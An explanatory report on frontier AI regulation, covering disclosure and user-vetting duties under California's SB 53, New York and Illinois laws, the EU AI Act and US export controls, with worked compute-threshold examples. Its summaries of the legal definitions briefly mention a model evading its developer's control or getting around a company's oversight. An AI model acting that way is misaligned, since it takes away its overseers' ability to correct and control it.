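# Risk disclosure and user vetting requirements for frontier AI developers

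## What risk disclosure and user vetting mean for frontier AI developers

Governments have begun to require the companies that build the most capable AI models to disclose risks and vet users. Disclosure means telling the public or an authority what severe risks a model carries, how the company tests for and limits them, and what has gone wrong in use. Vetting means checking who a customer is, and sometimes what they intend to do, before or while giving them access to a model.

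The law has moved much further on disclosure than on user vetting. California, New York and Illinois have enacted statutes on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares, and the European Union's AI Act imposes its own duties. Developers still mostly decide for themselves which users to vet and how thoroughly. Where the US government has intervened on vetting, it has used export control law, which is much older than the models.

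### Frontier models and how customers reach them

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that takes a great deal of data and computing power to train and can be used in many different applications. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, reserves the word "frontier" for the most capable foundation models. The models that qualify change quickly. The report's examples from March 2025 included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Fifteen months later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.8, a far newer model, among those less capable than the company's latest release.

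Laws need a more precise definition, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, explains that lawmakers chose a threshold based on the computing power used in training, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, reasoned that more compute typically produces more capability. They also warned that better algorithms would let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so governments would have to keep revising the threshold. A company that trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer, and several laws put heavier duties on large frontier developers, defined by revenue.

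Customers reach these models by four main routes, and what the developer knows about them differs a lot from one to the next.

With a chat product such as Anthropic's Claude.ai, the developer runs the application itself, so it holds the user's account and can monitor the conversations. But it knows who the user is only from what they entered at sign-up and whatever it has verified. In June 2026 Anthropic, then one of the leading developers, admitted that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

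An API lets a customer's own software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The customer is often another business with its own users. The developer knows who pays for the account and can inspect the requests, but may not know who is typing them. The commentary *Your Anonymous AI Usage Is Coming To An End* contrasts banks, which provide their service close to the end customer, with AI models, which sit nearer the middle of the technology stack, underneath other companies' products.

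Some developers also sell access to their models through cloud companies, which have the direct relationship with the customer. Anthropic, for example, offers its models through Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. How much the developer learns about these customers depends on its arrangement with the cloud company.

With an open-weight model, customers download the trained parameters and run the model on machines of their choice, so the developer has no user accounts to close or usage logs to read. Egan and Heim made the same point about hardware, noting that nobody can recall a chip after export, but a cloud provider can cut off rented computing power at any moment. Any vetting duty that assumes a continuing relationship with the user is therefore hard to apply once the weights are public.

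### What each duty is for

The case for disclosure starts with what only developers know about their models, because they run the tests before release and see the misuse afterwards. Bommasani and colleagues found "information deficits" in areas including safety practices, pre-deployment testing and the effects of models once in use. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on implementing California's law, describes a dilemma in which governments may lock in rules that do not work if they regulate early, or leave society exposed if they wait. Compulsory disclosure is meant to produce evidence for better rules later, while companies design their own precautions and public bodies check their claims.

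Developers disclose risk mainly through three kinds of document. A safety framework sets out how a developer assesses and limits severe risks across its models. A model report describes a single model's capabilities, the tests run on it, the remaining risks and the safeguards. Developers send an incident report to an authority after an event that the law defines as serious enough to report.

Disclosure has attracted support from people who are usually wary of regulation, partly, it seems, because it lets companies keep making the decisions about their models. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praised the state's "transparency-first" approach and contrasted it with the "heavy-handed" bill that the governor had vetoed the year before. New York then amended its own law to be similar to California's, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.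 CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks, but also notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI for fear of discouraging innovation.

User vetting is meant for capabilities that are valuable to most people who want them but dangerous in the hands of a few. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, gives the example of a cybersecurity firm that asks a model to find holes in a bank's systems so it can fix them. An unknown entity in North Korea might make the same request.

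Automated filters handle such cases poorly because the text of a request often does not reveal its purpose. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, to lower the chance of letting a harmful one through. The wider this safety margin, the more legitimate work the filters block. A developer can avoid this trade-off if it knows who the user is. Anthropic released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5, to a small number of trusted partners who use it for defence. Giving approved users capabilities that the public does not get is called trusted access.

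BlueDot Impact describes how a fuller vetting scheme might work. The AI company would verify each customer's identity, for instance with a document or a photograph, and ask what they want the model for. It would then build a risk profile that defines suspicious activity for that customer, check inputs and outputs against that profile, and report apparent crimes to the police. The scheme would cost money, make access harder for some users, and tie a verified name to conversations that may be very private.

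Developers have their own reasons to vet users, so they may not choose to vet the same people a government would. When OpenAI began requiring identity verification for its latest models, Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* listed preventing intellectual property theft and better enforcing usage limits among the likely motives.

Vetting also cannot replace disclosure, because it doesn't address every risk. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists the dangers that California requires large developers to assess. These include a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the user's identity matters a great deal. They also include a model evading its developer's control, which checking customers' identities does nothing to prevent.

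### Four kinds of legal force

News coverage tends to run together measures that bind companies in very different ways. Four kinds of legal force need separating:

- Binding law, which a company breaks at the risk of a penalty. California's SB 53, which makes developers publish safety documents and report critical incidents, as Brookings summarises, is the main American example.
- A government demand of uncertain legal basis. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).
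- A voluntary promise, which a company can withdraw. In August 2026 leading AI companies agreed to a framework for government review of their models that, as Fortune (2026) reported, the administration did not plan to publish.
- A bill, which obliges nobody until it passes. The federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is one; the reference list of *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) gives its date of introduction as 23 July 2026.

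The law behind the June demand is uncertain, since Anthropic complied within hours. As Just Security pointed out, the government published neither the order nor its legal basis, so commentators had to infer the statute. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the authority plausible and the facts unclear. An essay for the Harvard Law Review blog was more doubtful about the legal theory.

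The categories also overlap. Companies write their own safety frameworks, but Kodama and Chen explain that California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This could matter for vetting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework as promising identity screening for "users with high output needs". If a developer covered by SB 53 makes a promise like that in its framework, the promise becomes enforceable even though the law itself does not require vetting.

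Pressure can also make a voluntary commitment effectively mandatory. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 invited developers to show the government certain models before release, and expressly created no licensing requirement. Anthropic received the demand ten days later. The law firm HSF Kramer asked how voluntary the review could be, given the government's export control powers.

### The older systems behind the two duties

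The vocabulary of vetting comes from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules are used to detect money laundering and terrorist financing. Egan and Heim trace the American version to the Bank Secrecy Act and its later amendment by the USA PATRIOT Act. A bank must identify the customer and, if the customer is a company, its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The bank assesses the risk and examines customers who seem riskier more closely. It then monitors the account and reports suspicious activity to the Treasury's financial crime unit. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards that member countries write into their own laws.

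The early record of the US bank reporting rules is a warning to anyone copying them. Regulators did not enforce the rules from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was low. Reports rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money into smaller sums, which is called structuring. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to try the same with computing power, by dividing a large training project among several providers.

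By then the US government had tried to apply KYC to computing. President Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* (Federal Register, 2021) on 19 January 2021 to counter foreign cyberattacks. It directed the Commerce Department to write identification and record-keeping rules for American cloud providers with foreign customers, as the law firm Steptoe explained at the time.

Export licensing requires an exporter of a controlled item to get the state's permission first, whereas a bank that has done its checks normally decides for itself whether to take a customer. The main US statute for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Whether a transaction needs a licence depends on the item's classification on a control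 list, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. For some uses it also depends on what the exporter knows, which gives exporters a strong reason to investigate their customers.

BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company, without issuing a general rule, by sending it an "is informed" letter. The regulations also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, a "deemed export". A developer could therefore need a licence for a foreign user or employee who is in the United States. It is disputed whether someone who only sends prompts to a model receives any technology. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the June letter treated access through an API as a "release", and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called that use of export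 law unprecedented.

The legal basis for controls on chips and data centres is firmer. BIS has restricted advanced computing exports since October 2022, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that extends the controls to some remote use of chips. The rule also formally removed a control category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

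### Main events, January 2021 to December 2026

The table also includes Anthropic's identity checks and companies' agreements on government testing, both from spring 2026. Didit's *Anthropic Now Asks for Your Passport* (2026) gives the date of the identity checks, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) covers the agreements.

| Date | Event | Legal force | Source |
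|---|---|---|---|
| 19 January 2021 | President Trump orders customer identification rules for US cloud providers | Instruction to an agency | Federal Register |
| August 2025 | Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are due to start complying | Voluntary code under a binding law | Kodama and Chen |
| Late September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Binding law | Reason Foundation |
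| 19 December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act, with effect from 1 January 2027 | Binding law, not yet in effect | IAPP; Kodama and Chen |
| 15 April 2026 | Anthropic announces photo ID and selfie checks for some users | Company practice | Didit |
| 5 May 2026 | Commerce announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Voluntary promise | Axios |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 sets up government review of models before release | Voluntary framework | HSF Kramer |
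| 12 June 2026 | Commerce orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models; it lifts the controls on 30 June | Demand of uncertain basis | Anthropic |
| 23 July 2026 | Members of Congress introduce the FRONTIER Act | Bill | *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* |
| August 2026 | AI companies accept an unpublished framework for government review | Voluntary promise | Fortune |
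| 19 November 2026 | The BIS rule on remote use of AI chips takes effect, with public comment open until 19 January 2027 | Binding law | Morrison Foerster |

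## Which developers the rules cover

In most cases, the compute thresholds determine which developers the laws cover, but the laws differ on whose computing counts and how much discretion officials have. The US federal government has begun to define frontier models by what they can do rather than by compute, so far only for a voluntary scheme.

### The compute and revenue tests

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the state's threshold at 10^26 operations, counting both integer and floating-point operations. It defines a frontier developer to include anyone who has started training a model and intends to use that much compute, so the duties can begin before the model is finished.

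Under SB 53, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any source counts, so a small AI lab inside a big conglomerate is large, while a startup that has raised billions from investors but sold little is not. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a short report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large ones.

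New York and Illinois copied both of California's thresholds and limited their main penalties in the same way. New York did this in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced the original wording of the state's RAISE Act, and Illinois did it in the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three sets of thresholds "materially identical", so Illinois will almost certainly cover any developer active in the state that California or New York covers. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

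New York added its own limits by covering only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state and by exempting accredited New York universities doing academic research. Most businesses that use AI have no obligations under the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only licenses, hosts or builds on other developers' models is not a frontier developer.

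The EU sets two thresholds for training compute. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the AI Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities". It then counts as a model with systemic risk, and its developer must also assess and limit that risk, whatever the developer's revenue. The EU's AI Office can waive the presumption, as Kodama and Chen note. The Commission has broad leeway in judging whether a model matches "the most advanced models", according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. South Korea also has a compute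 threshold.

### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate is a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training process calculates how to correct it. Only active parameters count, because many large models use just a fraction of their parameters on any one token. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) describes two approaches to estimating compute, one based on architecture, which includes this formula, and one based on hardware. Hardware-based estimates generally start from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

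Take a model with 500 billion active parameters and 34 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.4 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26

That is just above the line in the three states. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes out at a tenth of this, just above the EU's line:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^25

All three states also count the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces what worked) and other material modifications. Suppose the larger model had trained on only 30 trillion tokens, for a total of 9 × 10^25 operations. If its developer then used 1.2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the model would cross the threshold. A company that keeps improving one base model could therefore become a frontier developer through an update. The definitions leave unclear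 how much related compute counts, such as the compute another model uses to generate training data.

| Hypothetical model | Estimated compute | California, New York, Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion active parameters, 34 trillion tokens | 1.02 × 10^26 | Frontier model | Presumed systemic risk |
| The same, 33 trillion tokens | 9.9 × 10^25 | Not covered | Presumed systemic risk |
| The same, 30 trillion tokens, plus 1.2 × 10^25 of later training | 1.02 × 10^26 | Frontier model | Presumed systemic risk |
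| 100 billion active parameters, 17 trillion tokens | 1.02 × 10^25 | Not covered | Presumed systemic risk |
| 30 billion active parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^24 | Not covered | General-purpose duties only |

The second row shows that a developer could stay outside the state laws by stopping training 3% earlier. This would probably reduce the model's performance very little.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

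Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model that took 1.02 × 10^26 operations to train, and fine-tunes it with another 10^23. The modified model still exceeds SB 53's compute threshold, because the total includes the original training run. But a company is a frontier developer under SB 53 only if it "has used, or intends to use" enough compute itself to meet the threshold. This company used about a thousandth of that amount, so the law does not cover it.

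The same wording seems to leave a gap. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model, yet neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. Illinois's law covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which might include the second company. An amendment in the Illinois General Assembly would have expressly treated an unaffiliated company that modifies a frontier model as a frontier developer if it met the definition for its own version, but that wording is not in the enacted law.

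The threshold for companies that modify a model is lower in the EU. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the model above, trained with 1.02 × 10^25 operations, a third is 3.4 × 10^24. If the original model carries systemic risk and the company cannot know or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

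Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than this. But the one-third figure is only a presumption, and Technology's Legal Edge describes the assessment as case by case. So in principle, a modification that used little compute could also count if it made a model much more dangerous.

### The case against compute tests, and for them

Compute tests miss some capable models, including some made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The last model in the table would be outside the state laws even if it were distilled from a frontier model. If the same company trained both, it would already be a frontier developer, but it would not have to publish a report on the smaller model, because that duty applies only to new frontier models.

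The New York State Senate's text of the first version of the RAISE Act defined "knowledge distillation", and Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes a second category of frontier model alongside those above 10^26 operations. The first category was limited to models that cost more than $100 million in compute. The 2026 amendments replaced these provisions with California's simpler definition.

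The thresholds also leave out the compute a model uses at run time, even though many models give better answers when they use more of it to reason first. Two models with the same training total can therefore differ a lot in capability. A developer can also make a released model more capable by letting it reason for longer, without adding to the legal total.

California's SB 53 acknowledges in its opening findings that its test is incomplete, because models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

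A fixed threshold can also come to cover too much as ordinary models grow past it. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the EU's threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had described an internal note that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. These priorities suggest that compute will remain the EU's main test for now.

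The main argument for using compute to decide which developers are covered is that a developer can estimate it in advance. It has to plan its chips and data before training, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use and whether it needs to prepare the documents. It can't be sure of the result of a capability test until there is a model to test, and even then the result depends on how hard the testers try. An auditor could also check compute against chip purchases and cloud bills. Outsiders have a harder time estimating it because developers often keep parameter and token counts secret.

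SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. All three criteria favour a threshold based on compute over one based on capability, though the department could still recommend a different compute threshold. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make.

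Compute seems most defensible as a first filter, an easy way to identify the developers whose models need a closer look. The state laws already work somewhat like this. Large developers that exceed the compute threshold must then publish safety frameworks in which they set their own capability thresholds for deciding when a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

### Capability-based tests

Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies must develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the determination after consulting other officials. The definition does not depend on training compute or revenue.

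A test like this could catch a small distilled model that was unusually good at hacking, which the state laws would miss. But it measures only cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify for being able to help someone make a biological weapon. It also meets California's criteria poorly, because outsiders cannot check a classified threshold and a developer can learn where its model stands only by asking the government. The secrecy matters less while the scheme is voluntary, but if Congress attached penalties to the same definition, developers could reasonably object that they could not know in advance whether the law applied to them.

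OpenAI wants Congress to pass binding rules of this general type. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called on its behalf for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation". Lehane wanted the rules to cover "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems and leave out startups and researchers far from the frontier.

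Those two aims can conflict. A strict capability test would cover a poorly funded lab that built a dangerous model, but a test of resources would exempt it. Lehane proposed common ways to measure capabilities but no specific threshold, so it is hard to say which aim would take priority. In *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Stanciuc (2026) was sceptical, observing that companies that ask for regulation usually want a particular kind.

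### Open-weight and internal-only models

The state definitions do not exempt open-weight models. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which includes publishing the weights. The developer of an open-weight frontier model must therefore produce the same report as one that offers its model only through an API. New York's law could apply to a developer with no business in the state if someone else runs its model on a server there, though enforcing it against a foreign company could be difficult. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk.

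Lehane argued that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name", because most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier. The 10^26 threshold already excludes many of these models, at least until developers train them with much more compute.

The rules are lighter for models that a company uses only internally. A model counts as deployed only if a third party gets access to it, so a developer can use a frontier model in its own research indefinitely without publishing a report on it. Giving the model to an outside group mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment either. But large developers must cover the risks of internal use in their safety frameworks and send summaries of any assessments of those risks to the state, by default every three months. Frontier developers of any size must also report serious incidents during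 internal use.

As written, the EU's rules on internal models are weaker than California's. The definition of a general-purpose model that Kodama and Chen quote excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". A developer that used a powerful model only to help build its successor could argue that the definition didn't cover it, while California would expect a large developer to assess the risk.

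## Published safety frameworks and model reports

The state laws require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers to publish a report on each new frontier model they release. California's SB 53 has required both since 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois copied most of its wording. The EU asks for similar documents but relies more on developers sending the full versions confidentially to a regulator.

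### What the documents must contain

The major developers were publishing safety frameworks before any law required them to. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53's findings but said that not all developers reported consistently enough to protect the public (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The act therefore requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering ten subjects.

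Most of the ten subjects concern stages in a model's development and use. The developer explains which capability thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies as a result, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. It also explains how it uses outside assessors, secures unreleased model weights, responds to serious incidents and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The other subjects concern the framework: the national and international standards it draws on, when the company updates it, and the internal governance that makes sure staff follow it.

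The act only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects. It sets no minimum standard for any of them and no limit on how much risk a developer may accept. A developer that barely used outside assessors could apparently comply by disclosing that.

The framework also has to deal only with catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

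- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Risks from information do not count if people could find that information in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model.

This seems to leave out many cyberattacks. It covers a model that shuts down a power grid on its own initiative, but probably not one that helps a human hacker do the same, with the hacker directing each step. That kind of help is one of the main kinds of misuse that user vetting is meant to prevent. Developers' frameworks already tend to cover offensive hacking, so the gap may matter more for what the state can enforce than for what companies publish.

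The act requires much less of small developers than of large ones in the model report, which it calls a transparency report. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Readers can learn little about a model's dangers from these items. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the longer technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

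### Publication, updates and redactions

A developer must publish a model report by the time outsiders can use the model. It must review its safety framework at least once a year. If it changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

Suppose a company releases a model on 1 March and decides on 10 April to raise the threshold at which it treats a model as dangerous for biological weapons. It must publish the model report by 1 March and the revised framework, with reasons for the change, by 10 May. The act sets no standard for those reasons. For up to a month, the company might be following a looser rule than the one on its website, unless a court held that the published version bound it until the new one appeared.

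A developer must also publish a report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. But the developer decides what counts as substantial and explains how in its framework. A company that sets a high threshold and updates its models often could add considerable new capability without publishing a new report.

The developer may redact what it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

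SB 53 gives no government official the right to see that full text, though the attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation or lawsuit. Outside readers, and ordinarily the state, therefore have to take the company's word that a redaction was necessary.

### Confidential summaries of internal use

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, which the public never sees. The summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

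The duty applies only to assessments the developer has made, and the act gives the office no power to order one. If a company commits in its framework to quarterly assessments, skipping one would break the framework and expose the company to a penalty, but there seems to be little the state could do if the framework is vague about timing.

### Penalties and whistleblowers

SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just over the $500 million annual revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

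Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. This rule could apply to a blog post or an interview as well as to a framework. Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. The first rule also applies to smaller frontier developers, but they face no civil penalty for breaking it.

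*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study from the research organisation SaferAI, noted that what counts as breaking a framework remained legally unsettled. The act also does not specify how to count violations. If a company skips a promised test on five models, it may have committed one violation or five.

The attorney general will often depend on insiders to learn of a breach. Under SB 53, frontier developers may not prevent employees who work on the risk of serious incidents from reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to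 their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Employees in other roles must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Where New York and Illinois differ

The framework's ten subjects, the contents of the model report and the grounds for redaction are almost the same in all three states. The states differ mostly in who supervises the developers and what that office can do.

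| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Model reports from 1 January 2027, frameworks from 1 January 2028 |
| Supervising office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
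| Different schedule for internal-use summaries | Developer chooses and informs the office | Office must agree | Agency must agree |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Automatic access to unredacted documents | Nobody | Nobody | Independent auditor, from 2028 |

New York's law, in the New York State Senate's text, requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. A court might read this as requiring more than California's "approaches", though the legislature did not say how much more. The office's rulemaking power is probably more important. The office can add reporting or publication requirements that serve safety and transparency, and the act specifically mentions requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that California gave its own office no such general power. The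 law firm also said that the Department of Financial Services, which has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade, might seek a similar role in AI.

From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. The act gives the office no grounds for turning a company down, though the requirement otherwise looks a little like a licence.

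New York's RAISE Act originally set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 cut these to $1 million and $3 million. The law also lacks whistleblower protections, as CSIS noted, which could make violations harder to find in New York than in California.

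*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed the state's act on 6 July 2026. The act's whistleblower provisions follow California's, and its registration and penalty provisions follow New York's. It adds a requirement that large developers provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to check. It also lets the independent auditors that large developers must hire from 2028 see the unredacted versions of what those developers publish.

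During 2027, a large developer's model report in Illinois must summarise assessments made under a framework that the state does not yet require. This should cause little trouble, because the same companies will already have written a framework for California.

### The EU's confidential reports

The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). All developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The risks include cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement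 of AI Act from August 2* (2026). CSIS found that the EU covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any state law, since it does not require 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

The EU AI Act sets out these obligations in fairly general terms, and the 2025 Code of Practice details how to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't must show compliance another way.

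The Code's safety and security chapter requires a framework and a model report, as California does, but specifies their contents in more detail. A signatory has to define measurable tiers of risk, state which safeguards a model needs at each tier, and estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. It must then explain in the model report why the remaining risk is acceptable. The chapter suggests limiting access to vetted users as one safeguard.

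Signatories must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, their unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. They must submit the model report by the time the model goes on the market, although a signatory acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to complete it. Signatories may withhold information from the report only if national security law requires them to. They must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

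The public may see much less, because signatories publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. A European regulator can compare the full documents of competing companies, while a Californian official normally reads the same redacted text as the public. California's approach probably serves researchers and journalists better.

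Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to correct a breach. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so the limit is 3% for any company with turnover above €500 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million, hundreds of times the most California could seek for a single violation. The office can also fine developers for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests.

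The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, has since postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, but it did not delay enforcement against model developers.

The AI Office quickly began using its powers, sending developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler remarked that these "simple" requests were not as simple as their title suggested. The office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, companies that build on the models and whistleblowers. Its capacity is a bigger worry than its legal powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. That unit would have to keep up with several of the best-funded companies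 in the world.

### How good the published frameworks are

Evidence on how well developers have complied is still thin. In November 2026, a year after SB 53 passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues set out to guide the implementation of laws like it, and they still listed the level of detail in frameworks among the choices facing California. The most systematic assessment of the frameworks is SaferAI's study, which came out just before SB 53 took effect and so covers promises that companies made when they were writing mostly for themselves.

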